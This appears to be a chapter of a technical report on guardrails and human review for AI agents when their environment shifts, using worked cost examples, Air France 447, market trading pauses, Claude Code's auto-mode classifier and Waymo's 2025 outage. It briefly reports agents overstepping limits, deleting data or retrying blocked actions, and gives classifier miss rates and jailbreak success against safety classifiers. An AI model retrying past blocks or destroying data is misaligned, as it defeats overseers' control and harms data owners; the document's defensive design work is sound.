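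### When a restriction is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability, given the alarm, that a harmful shift has occurred. Let $H$ be the harm that a restriction would prevent if it has, and $C$ the cost of restricting. The guardrail should restrict the agent if

$$p \times H > C.$$

It is easy to overestimate $p$. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful shifts, raises a false alarm in 1% of windows without one, and one window in 1,000 contains one. By Bayes' rule,

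$$p = \frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 8.7\%.$$

About eleven alarms will sound in 1,000 windows, and about one of them will reflect a real shift. If pausing after a real shift would prevent $50,000 of harm, the expected benefit of pausing after an alarm is about $4,340. A pause is therefore worthwhile if it costs $500, even though most alarms are false, but not if it costs $5,000.

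The answer depends heavily on how common shifts are, which a team rarely knows. If only one window in 10,000 contained a shift, $p$ would be 0.9% and the expected benefit about 470 dollars, so even the 500-dollar pause would no longer be worth its cost.

More evidence can make clear whether to pause. Suppose the maintenance agent's guardrail responds to the alarm by scanning the disk, and the scan also catches 95% of shifts with 1% false positives. If the scan's mistakes are independent of the monitor's, a positive result raises $p$ to 90%, which easily justifies the 5,000-dollar pause, and a negative one lowers it to 0.5%, which doesn't justify even the 500-dollar pause. But the guardrail has to hold the deletion while the scan runs, and the scan adds little evidence if it relies on the same misleading label as the monitor.

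$H$ includes only the harm that a restriction can still prevent. If the agent has already destroyed 40,000 dollars' worth of records when the alarm sounds, at most 10,000 dollars' worth can still be saved. At a probability of 8.7%, a restriction then prevents an expected loss of at most about 870 dollars. Some restrictions also leave part of the risk in place, so when several responses are possible, the guardrail should add the cost of each to the expected harm that would remain, and choose the one with the lowest total.

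Suppose moving files to a holding area instead of deleting them costs 300 dollars and leaves 2,500 dollars of the possible harm, while stopping the agent costs 5,000 dollars and leaves none:

| Response | Expected total in dollars if $p$ is 8.7% | Expected total in dollars if $p$ is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Log and continue | 4,340 | 45,000 |
| Move files to a holding area | 517 | 2,550 |
| Stop the agent | 5,000 | 5,000 |

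The holding area has the lowest total in both columns, and it beats continuing once $p$ exceeds about 0.6%. A cheap, reversible response therefore makes the monitor's accuracy much less important. Stopping becomes attractive when the reversible response would leave much of the harm. If deletions could also cause outages, and the holding area left 25,000 dollars of harm, stopping would be the best choice when $p$ exceeded about 19%.

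These totals are averages, so a company that could survive many small losses but not a single large one should restrict its agent sooner than the rule suggests.

### Handing over to something simpler

Control engineers have a standard design, the Simplex architecture, for overriding a controller they don't fully trust. It dates from the 1990s. A complex controller that performs well but hasn't been verified runs the machine most of the time. A second controller is simple enough to verify, and a decision module chooses which controller's commands reach the machine. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out that the complex controller can be a neural network or even a human pilot.

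The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe. A car at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop on a dry road once the brakes are on, so a driving instructor who brakes ten metres from a wall has braked too late. Engineers therefore work out the set of states from which the simple controller can recover, and the module switches if the next command would take the machine outside that set.

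Verifying even the simple controller can be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that checks at run time can replace verifying it in advance. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. This version looks more promising for language-model agents, because their developers can rarely prove anything about a fallback in advance but can often test whether it would work now. For example, a guardrail could confirm before each deletion that the backup system can restore that file.

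The maintenance agent's simple controller might be a script that deletes files older than 30 days from one named cache folder and does nothing else. It would free much less space than the agent, but an engineer could read the whole script in a minute.

A related idea in automated driving is the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it can't or shouldn't finish its trip. "Minimal" means the lowest risk available, not zero risk. Stopping on the hard shoulder is fairly safe, but a car whose steering has failed may have to stop in a live lane. Bensalem and colleagues include the minimal risk condition among an agent's responses to leaving its operating conditions. For a software agent, it would be a state with no half-finished tasks and no services waiting for the agent's next action.

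Both designs assume that the fallback still works in the new environment. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states part of this assumption, noting that Simplex guarantees safety only if the simple controller and the decision module run correctly, and that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. But software that runs correctly can still fail because the environment has changed. The drain in the water-tank example removes at most 1 litre per second, which is more than enough for an unexplained inflow of 0.15 litres per second. If a burst pipe adds 1.5 litres per second, the level keeps rising with the drain fully open, and a tank with 10 litres of space left overflows in 20 seconds.

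### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, gives the sequence of events.

The aircraft calculated its speed from the pressure in Pitot probes, small tubes that face the airflow. Its flight-control computers normally used the median of three speeds and rejected any speed that differed too much from the other two. If the remaining two also disagreed, or if the speed in use fell by more than 30 knots in one second, the computers switched to a different set of control laws. At 2:10:05, ice crystals probably blocked the probes, and the speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The monitoring correctly treated the data as unreliable, and the autopilot and automatic thrust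 disconnected.

The fallback was for the two copilots to fly by hand under a set of control rules Airbus calls alternate law. Under normal law, the computers limit the angle at which the wings meet the air, so the aircraft can't stall (lose lift because that angle is too steep) even if a pilot pulls the stick fully back. Alternate law removes this protection and leaves only a stall warning. The crew lost the autopilot, their speed readings and stall protection within moments of each other.

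The pilot at the controls raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, slowed down and stalled. According to the passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, investigators attributed the excessive inputs to startle and emotional shock when the autopilot disconnected. The left display showed the wrong airspeed for only 29 seconds, but the crew never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for that failure. The copilots had not practised that procedure at high altitude. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, when the aircraft was already in a stall.

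The stall warning then stopped after sounding continuously for 54 seconds, although the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. To prevent spurious warnings, the system ignores its angle sensors when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. Confusingly, the warning came back when the pilot later did the right thing and lowered the nose, because the speeds became valid again. An agent's guardrail would make the equivalent mistake if it treated a disk scan that returns nothing as a clean result.

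Disconnecting the autopilot was defensible, because an autopilot that trusted a reading of 60 knots could also have flown dangerously. A suitable procedure existed, but it could help only if two startled pilots recognised their situation within seconds, using instruments that the same ice had disrupted. A guardrail that hands the maintenance agent's work to an engineer at 3 a.m. depends on similar conditions, and the team should test those conditions as carefully as the software.

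### The trading pauses of 24 August 2015

US stock exchanges stop trading in a share for a few minutes if its price moves too far too quickly. The SEC approved this mechanism, called limit up-limit down, in May 2012, according to its *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. After a pause, the exchange holds an auction to find a price at which trading can resume.

On 24 August 2015, after Shanghai's stock market fell more than 8%, US markets had 1,278 of these trading pauses. The SEC counted 999 of them on NYSE Arca, an exchange that specialises in exchange-traded funds (shares in a basket of investments). Those 999 pauses affected only 302 securities, so 697 were repeats.

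The fallback itself helped cause many of the repeat pauses. Arca let the price in a reopening auction differ from the last trade by at most 1% for securities above 50 dollars, 2% for those between 25 and 50 dollars, and 5% for those below that. If a fund had last traded at 60 dollars and buyers would now pay only 54, the auction couldn't go below 59.40 dollars, so some sellers would find no buyer. Their orders would remain when trading resumed, push the price down and trigger another pause. The same thing happened in reverse as prices recovered. The SEC concluded that wider limits, or none, would have led to fewer repeat pauses. In a filing published in the Federal Register, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2015), Arca agreed that its limits were "too narrow" and proposed 3%, 5% and 10% instead.

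Arca's fallback used narrow limits, which relied on the last price being a good guide to the next one. That is reasonable after an anomaly, such as a single freak trade. The fallback failed because the whole market had shifted.

The limits did not cause the original turmoil. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, trace the pauses in exchange-traded funds to a surge in trading while people willing to quote prices were withdrawing. It is unclear how much the pauses drove traders away. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) describes three funds that track the S&P 500. Two followed the index's futures contract fairly closely. The third paused twice, and between the pauses the gap between its buying and selling prices reached more than 250 times its usual size. The analysis was exploratory and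 can't show whether the pauses widened that gap or the fund paused because its market was already failing.

A larger safeguard, which would have paused the entire market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 had fallen 7%, never triggered. The biggest fund tracking the index fell 7.8%, but the official index fell only 5.2%, according to the SEC research note reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The index took its prices from each share's home exchange, and by 9:35 only 38% of the index's New York Stock Exchange companies had started trading. The index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest. No one knows whether a full halt would have helped, but the decision not to halt relied partly on prices from before the shift.

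### Deny, explain, then ask

Claude Code's auto mode usually blocks one action and lets the agent continue. Its classifier starts with a fast filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier examines the same information again and reasons about it at length. In Anthropic's tests, this second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

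If the classifier still flags the action as dangerous, the action doesn't run. The agent receives a reason (in most sessions, the name of the rule it broke) and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, auto mode pauses after three denials in a row, or 20 in total, and the software prompts the user about actions again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves one. If a check produces no verdict, the software denies the action, which avoids the silence that misled the crew of Air France 447.

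With this design, a false alarm normally causes only a single retry. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 500 harmless actions would have two false denials on average. If every denial ended the session, and denials were independent, about 87% of such sessions would end early. Denials are common enough for this to matter. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of sessions at one company included at least one.

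The disadvantage is that a reckless agent gets more attempts. If the classifier had a 17% chance of missing each dangerous attempt, independently of the others, at least one of three would get through 43% of the time. The true figure may be lower, because similar attempts probably succeed or fail together. But some agents keep trying, as Mythos 5 did in the replays of its incident.

The guardrail's behavior when nobody is available to ask also matters. In Anthropic's original description, an unattended run would end at the denial limit. According to the current documentation, the action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. Continuing suits a harmless overnight job with one misjudged command. For an agent that deletes files, the team should probably add its own limit and end the run there.

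Auto mode also accounts for reversibility. By default, it stops an agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, but lets the agent delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the session. Most edits inside a project folder skip the classifier because developers can review them through version control. A user can also forbid an action in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". Anthropic warns that compaction can remove that message, as happened in the Yue inbox incident, and recommends a fixed deny rule when the user needs a guarantee.

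### Responses for the maintenance agent

The maintenance team can combine how easily someone could undo an action with how strong the evidence of a harmful shift is. The percentages below come from the worked example.

| Action | One alarm (about 9%) | Alarm confirmed by a second, independent source (about 90%) | Direct check finds customer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read file names, measure free space | Continue and log | Continue and log in more detail | Continue, and record where the records are |
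| Move a file to the holding area | Scan the disk first, then continue | Require approval | Block on that machine |
| Delete a file with a tested backup | Move it to the holding area instead | Require approval | Block on that machine |
| Delete a file for good, or empty the holding area | Hold until a person has looked | Block | Block, and keep everything already in the holding area |

Reading stays available in every column because people need the evidence and reading can't destroy a file. If the agent could also send data outside the company, reading customer records would need its own restriction.

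A response should cover only the machines that the evidence concerns. If a scan finds records on twelve machines, the agent can keep working on the others after scanning them too. If a check shows that someone has widened the agent's credentials, the response should cover the whole fleet. A response can also spread further than intended. On 31 March 2015, NYSE Arca wanted to suspend its own trading in 134 securities because of a software fault. According to the SEC, staff ran the wrong procedure from their manual and stopped trading in those securities on every exchange for about 20 minutes. The maintenance team should rehearse its responses on a few machines before it needs them.

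The holding area, where files wait before the agent erases them, can fill up, so it needs its own check. It must be on separate storage, because moving a file within the same disk frees no space. Suppose it holds 2 terabytes and the agent normally moves 100 gigabytes there a day, which gives people 20 days to notice a mistake. If a migration raises that to 500 gigabytes a day, the holding area fills in four days. The agent must then stop clearing disks or erase files earlier than planned, at the time when recovering them matters most. The team could reserve more space, set an alarm at 50% full, and prevent the guardrail from shortening the waiting period automatically.

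### Why stopping half-way can do harm

Whether it is safe to stop an agent depends on what the agent is doing when the alarm sounds. Suppose the maintenance agent has to free up space on the full disk that holds a test database. It plans to shut the database down, move the old log files, and start the database again. If a guardrail stops the agent after the first step, the database stays offline, and everyone who depends on it has an outage that would not have happened if the agent had finished or never started.

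The order of the steps determines how dangerous an interruption is. If an agent moves customer records by copying them, checking the copy and then deleting the originals, a stop before the deletion leaves two copies, which wastes space but loses nothing. If it deletes each original before checking the copy, a stop at the wrong moment may leave only a damaged copy. Databases solve this problem with transactions, which either complete every step or undo them all. Many agent tasks span several systems that share no transaction, so developers have to write the undo steps themselves.

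A guardrail should know at which points the agent can safely stop. When an alarm sounds, it can let the agent continue to the next one if every step on the way is reversible. If the next step is irreversible, the guardrail should block it immediately and run the undo steps for any unfinished work. It should run these steps from fixed code, because the agent's judgment may have failed.

Even a complete stop needs exceptions for actions that restore a service, such as restarting the database. An exception is safe only if its action is still valid after the shift. If a live application has started using the test database, restarting the database while half its files are in the holding area could corrupt the application's data. The undo steps should put the files back before the restart.

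Blocking the agent's next action also doesn't stop commands that are already running. A recursive deletion can continue after the agent that launched it has stopped, and PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. The guardrail must be able to end those processes and revoke the credentials they use. Ending a deletion early limits the loss, but ending a database upgrade early may damage the files it was changing, so the team has to decide in advance which commands the guardrail may end.

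## Human review, revised rules and returning to normal operation

Several responses in the last section hold an action until a person has looked at it. This protects people only if the agent asks about the right actions and someone answers in time. Researchers have mostly worked on getting the agent to ask about the right actions, but delays in answering contributed to traffic jams in San Francisco in December 2025.

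### The theory of asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can't learn by trial and error because a single mistake may be irreparable. At each of $T$ steps, the agent receives an input $x_t$ and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates what to do. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through all of them. The agent's regret is the difference between the mentor's probability and its own:

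$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t\big(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

where $\pi^m(x_t)$ is the mentor's action and $y_t$ is the agent's.

As the number of steps $T$ grows, the total regret should approach zero, and so should the share of steps on which the agent asks for help. Learning theory usually requires only the average regret per step to approach zero, which is too weak here. For example, a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe at each step adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe over 1,000 steps.

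The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization:

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

If the agent faces $x$ but does what the mentor would do for $x'$, the added risk is at most $L$ times the distance between the two inputs. This assumption fails if the distance measures only the spelling of folder names, because names as similar as "customer_test" and "customer_latest" can belong to folders with very different risks.

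Local generalization alone is not enough to prevent catastrophe. Suppose the inputs lie on a line divided into many short sections, and a coin toss decides the right action in each section. The agent can't use the mentor's answer in one section to work out the right action in another, so if it rarely asks, it has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, but there are so many that catastrophe becomes almost certain, even though the mentor would always have avoided it.

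The positive result therefore also requires a known class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. At random times, it queries the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer. Otherwise it picks a policy according to the weights and takes that policy's action, unless the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose that action. In that case it queries the mentor. The weights make mistakes rare, and the distance rule limits the harm from each one. An out-of-distribution score could serve as the distance.

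If $n$ numbers describe each input, and the other quantities in the bounds stay fixed, the guarantees are

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] = O\big(T^{-1/(2n+1)} \log T\big), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{questions}] = O\big(T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)} \log T\big),$$

where $O$ means "at most a constant times". Consider a million steps, and ignore the constants and logarithms. With one number per input, the regret term is 0.01 and the agent asks about 100,000 questions. With ten numbers, the regret term is 0.52 and the agent asks about 720,000. A language-model agent's situation takes far more than ten numbers to describe, so the theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle but does not offer a useful bound for such an agent.

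*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions permanently change what they encounter next, and which have to achieve something as well as avoid disaster. Without help, an agent can't solve this problem, because an untried action might lead to lasting success or ruin. With a mentor, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, while the rate at which it asks for help falls towards zero.

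Both theorems handle unfamiliar inputs better than familiar inputs whose meaning has changed. The maintenance agent would ask the mentor about the first enormous video files. But live customer data under the usual label would look familiar, so it could be discovered only if the agent asked one of its occasional random questions and the mentor inspected the disk instead of the label. The theorems also assume the mentor always answers immediately.

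### Experiments on when to yield control

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, tested rules for deciding when an agent should ask for help. A novice agent that had mastered a set of training tasks faced harder or altered ones. At each step it could act or, for a penalty, hand control to an expert it had never worked with, and it could take control back later. The researchers compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm.

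No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. In several, asking for help at random, with a probability chosen beforehand, beat more sophisticated methods. Methods based on the novice's confidence significantly outperformed an out-of-distribution detector in 10 environments, though the comparison included only one type of detector.

Results improved substantially in 10 environments when the researchers let a learning algorithm practise in the test environments with the expert, which showed that better decisions were possible. The algorithm usually did better with the raw observations than with only the novice's internal activations or output probabilities. The novice had apparently learned little about when it needed help, since its training had not required it to.

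A team can't practise with a shift that hasn't happened yet, but it can rehearse for one. Danesh and colleagues trained a deliberately weak copy of the novice and let the original play the expert, then used this pair to choose each method's settings. Methods tuned this way came out ahead in 14 of the 19 environments. That figure probably overstates how well the approach works, because they left out environments where they could not make the weak copy resemble the novice on the test tasks. A company could try the same thing by having an older model do its agent's work and the current model answer the older model's questions.

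The success of random asking would not carry over to irreversible actions. In a video game, the expert can often make up for the novice's mistakes a few steps later, but nobody can make up for a deleted record that way. An agent that asks on a random 30% of steps takes 70% of its irreversible actions without asking.

### The San Francisco outage

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., according to its reply to a state regulator's questions (Waymo, 2026). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes they also request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer.

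This worked for the first few hours. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo had been sending cars back to the depot since about 3 p.m. because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5:55 p.m. it suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

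The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff or first responders had to retrieve the rest. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a San Francisco transportation authority (SFCTA) account of a city hearing, puts the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500, but that figure probably counts stops rather than cars. More seriously, it reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire.

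Each car's caution was reasonable on its own, but all the cars became uncertain at the same time for the same reason. Suppose each of 829 cars has a 1% chance of requesting help in any given minute. If the cars are independent, about eight request help per minute, and staff who can answer 17 requests per minute will almost always keep up. If a blackout raises the chance to 10% for every car, about 83 request help per minute, and data from ordinary days would not show that a capacity of 17 is too low.

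Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. The fallback therefore also depended on certain conditions, including a small enough fleet. After the outage, the company said it was adapting the requests to its current scale.

#### Changes and objections

Waymo has since added an alert that sounds when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and send fewer requests. At the hearing in March 2026, the company apologised and described a new system for deciding which problems to handle first. It declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars, so outsiders can't judge whether it could cope with a similar surge.

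Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argued that regulators should now require proof that the company could handle an earthquake. An earthquake might cut communication links as well as power, and then no number of remote assistants would help.

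In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith objects to what the cars did while they waited. He wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard that rules out stopping in an active lane where a human driver would not stop. He also suspects that the industry manages requests for help badly, and notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, an operator has to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Part of this is speculation, but Waymo's later account of a backlog is consistent with it.

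#### What regulators did

In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which authorises paid rides, approved Waymo's expansion without ruling on the outage. San Diego's transit agency had cited the outage in a protest, but CPUC staff judged the protest outside the scope of the review in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions and found the answer responsive, meaning that Waymo had supplied the required information, but they did not find that its procedures would work.

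California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted broader rules in April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). They set training requirements for remote assistants, require more reporting on immobilised vehicles and let the department limit fleet sizes (Transport Topics, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*). Companies must also answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds (ABC7 News, *Driverless cars can now get citations*). City officials had complained at the March hearing that one response took almost an hour.

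Later events suggest that the problem is broader than blackouts. After Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on 4 July 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards and cited reports that manual overrides for public safety staff had not worked as designed (ABC7 News, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again when several cars could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026), a problem that a map of blacked-out regions would not have helped with. The same week, after separate incidents in construction zones, the company had to stop driving on California's freeways (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

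### How a queue grows

Suppose a company's agents normally send 100 requests an hour to reviewers who can answer 300. A shift then raises the number to 500. If $\lambda$ is the number of requests per hour and $c$ is the reviewers' capacity, the backlog after $t$ hours and the wait for the newest request are

$$B = (\lambda - c)\,t, \qquad W = \frac{B}{c}.$$

| Time since the rise | Requests waiting | Wait for the newest request |
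|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 13 | 3 minutes |
| 55 minutes | 183 | 37 minutes |
| 2 hours | 400 | 80 minutes |

The backlog also lasts longer than the shift that caused it. If requests fall back after two hours to 100 per hour, the reviewers need another two hours to clear the backlog.

Early warning helps because the queue is short at first. An alert that triggers when requests in the past 15 minutes reach twice the usual number would sound about four minutes after the rise. In San Francisco, the service was suspended about 55 minutes after requests surged.

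Spare capacity also helps, but it is expensive. To keep waits below ten minutes for the first two hours, the company would need enough reviewers to handle about 462 requests an hour, more than four times the normal demand. Reviewers would also handle many similar requests in a row, which is when the testers of Claude Code became careless.

Grouping requests that have the same cause usually takes less work. If half of the 400 additional requests an hour don't need a separate answer, total demand falls to 300 an hour and the queue stops growing. When a migration causes alarms on 400 test machines, the maintenance agent's guardrail should send reviewers one question about the migration, with a list of the machines.

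A mistake in a grouped answer can also affect 400 cases at once, so the reviewer should inspect a random sample before approving the group. If a tenth of the machines hold customer data, a sample of 20 will miss all of them about 12% of the time, while a sample of 45 will do so less than 1% of the time. Finding even one such machine is a reason to split the group.

An agent needs something safe to do while it waits for a reviewer. A car should leave the traffic lane if it can. The maintenance agent can leave the file alone and work on another machine, but only until the disk fills up. Reviewers should therefore handle a disk that is 98% full before one that is 60% full, whichever request came first. If nobody answers in time, the guardrail should move the file to the holding area and never treat silence as approval.

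### Three ways to revise the rules

Reviewers' answers are also evidence about how to change a rule so that the same question doesn't come up again. Three recent methods use this evidence differently.

#### Retraining on flagged cases

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) first measured how well a fixed guardrail blocks new attacks. LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used safety classifier, blocked 72% of 100 harmful requests written in plain language. When the researchers disguised the same requests with three kinds of jailbreak, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12% of them.

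Their alternative is a much smaller model that measures the Mahalanobis distance from each prompt to the centres of its safe and unsafe training examples. If a prompt is far from both centres, the system treats it as a new kind of attack and retrains the model on it, changing only a small part of the model to help preserve its earlier training.

The detector found 95.5% of the unfamiliar jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. Its F1 score, which combines the two rates, was 96.1%. The guardrail reached its best defence against a new attack after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard. After all the updates, the guardrail's F1 score on familiar prompts was 85%, while the best LlamaGuard version scored 80%.

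These results depend on unfamiliar prompts being attacks, but in real use many are harmless, like the Swahili conversations in the MOOD benchmark. A guardrail that learned to block every unfamiliar prompt would soon block a new group of customers, so a person should label the flagged prompts before the model trains on them.

#### Building policies from sparse reports

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) leaves the guardrail's model unchanged and gives it a growing memory of written policies. Users occasionally report a wrong decision, and a language model turns the reports into general policies, such as one that allows sharing public information. Where similar cases have different right answers, the system adds narrower rules, which contributed the largest improvements in the paper's tests.

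A policy that has been right once has a perfect record but little evidence behind it. LiSA therefore uses a cautious estimate of each general policy's accuracy:

$$\text{confidence} = Q_\delta\big(\text{Beta}(1+s,\; 1+c)\big),$$

where $s$ is the number of cases that support the policy, $c$ is the number that contradict it, and $Q_\delta$ is the value that the true accuracy exceeds with probability $1-\delta$. With $\delta$ at 5%, one supporting case gives a confidence of 22%, and 20 give 87%.

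Policies that allow actions can have a higher threshold than policies that refuse them. If the threshold is 90% for allowing and 50% for refusing, and no cases contradict the policy, the guardrail needs 28 supporting cases before it uses a policy that allows deletions and four before it uses one that refuses them.

Kim and colleagues simulated deployment on three benchmarks, two about privacy and one about harmful agent tasks, with feedback only on wrong decisions. LiSA outperformed the unmodified guardrail and other memory-based methods, and its performance held up when 20% of the reports were mislabeled. Random errors like these partly cancel out, so errors that all lean the same way would be harder to handle.

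Evidence from before a shift can also keep a policy's confidence too high afterward. If a policy that allows deletions has 200 supporting cases from before the customer data arrived, it takes about 15 reported mistakes to bring its confidence below 90%, by which time the maintenance agent could have lost 15 records.

#### Learning rules from labelled traces

*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from rules that experts wrote and edits them automatically. The program takes a set of traces, which are records of an agent's actions, each labeled safe or unsafe. It finds the traces the current rules get wrong and works out which conditions best separate the false alarms from the missed dangers. It then tries edits based on those conditions and keeps the best one. For example, it might change "block destructive commands" to "block destructive commands unless the target is a temporary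 file".

On 291 traces from coding agents and simulated robots, the F1 scores reached 0.98 and 0.93. False positives fell by up to 94%, and the rules stopped changing after four or five rounds. Ma and colleagues report that the rules also worked on new tasks. Since the program chooses edits by their score on labelled traces, a team should still set some of those traces aside for a final test.

AutoSpec can combine only the conditions in its library, which has 16 to 24 per domain. If none of them tests for customer records, AutoSpec can't produce a rule about them, however many labelled traces it has. But an engineer can read the finished rule and notice what is missing. An engineer can also do this with LiSA's policies, although a language model still has to interpret them. It is much harder to do with AdaptiveGuard's updated parameters.

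### The risk of a harmful new normal

There is a good case for letting guardrails adapt automatically. Attackers can invent new disguises faster than a committee can revise the rules, and an outdated rule causes false alarms, after which people get used to approving requests without reading them. Waymo's confirmation requests also show that a cautious rule can become harmful if nobody updates it as conditions change.

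If a monitor judges new results only against recent ones, harm can grow gradually without raising an alarm. Suppose a monitor checks the share of deletions that were wrong each month and raises an alarm if it has risen by more than one percentage point since the previous month. If the share rises by half a point a month, it goes from 1% to 7% in a year without an alarm. A monitor with a fixed limit of 4% would raise one in the seventh month.

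Feedback from users can cause the same problem. People notice a blocked action immediately, but they may not miss a deleted file for months. Suppose they report half of all wrong refusals and one in twenty wrong approvals. If the guardrail makes 20 mistakes of each kind, it receives ten reports that it is too strict and one that it is too lenient. A system that learns from these reports will loosen its rules, even though the two kinds of mistake are equally common and the wrong approvals probably do more damage.

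A reasonable compromise is to let the system tighten rules by itself but require a person's approval to loosen them. The reference data used to detect unfamiliar inputs can change more freely, as when WATCH adapts to a new mix of inputs, because changing it affects what looks unusual, not how much harm is acceptable. Automatic tightening should expire unless someone confirms it, since too many restrictions can overload reviewers.

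Waymo's fix loosens a rule by having cars in a marked region ask for confirmation less often. Anyone judging whether this is safe would want to know how often remote assistants had stopped a car from making a mistake at a dark signal. Neither Waymo's public account of the outage nor its reply to the regulator includes that figure.

### When to resume normal operation

A restriction should end when the team has evidence that the rule works again. A lack of alerts is weak evidence, because a restricted agent does less and so produces fewer errors. In January 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission asked whether a company should have to show how it resolved the problem before it gets a suspended permit back. Waymo replied that commission staff should generally be able to reinstate permits without the formal filing the commission had suggested for driverless services.

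For the maintenance agent, the team should first identify the cause and check that it explains all the alarms. If a migration script moved customer data to 12 machines but 15 machines show unusual errors, something else is wrong with the other three. Restoring the agent's permissions after fixing the 12 would leave that second problem in place.

The team should then retest the rule under the new conditions. It can let the agent propose deletions, move the files to the holding area and have engineers check them. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of deletions are wrong, the engineers need 299 randomly chosen deletions with no mistakes, or 473 with one mistake. They should choose the number in advance, because checking until the result looks good would make the test too lenient. Results from before the migration don't count. If customer data appears only at the end of each quarter,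 a mid-quarter test doesn't cover it.

If the change is permanent, the monitor also needs new reference data. The team should collect it from machines that have passed the direct checks and exclude data from the disrupted period around the migration. An out-of-distribution detector set to flag 1% of familiar inputs needs at least 99 calibration examples, so the restriction should last at least until the team has collected that many. If the old conditions have returned, the team can go back to the old reference data, but it should keep both sets in case the shift recurs.

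Finally, the threshold for lifting the restriction should be lower than the one for imposing it, as in Hamilton's rule for recessions. In the stock-market example, a guardrail with a single threshold of 50% would lift the restriction after two quiet days. A guardrail that imposes the restriction above 80% and lifts it below 20% would lift it after three, when the probability of turbulence falls to 19%. That is only one extra day, so the team might also require three readings in a row below 20%, which would take five quiet days. A single high reading should still be enough to impose the restriction, because waiting for confirmation could lead to the loss of a customer's only records.

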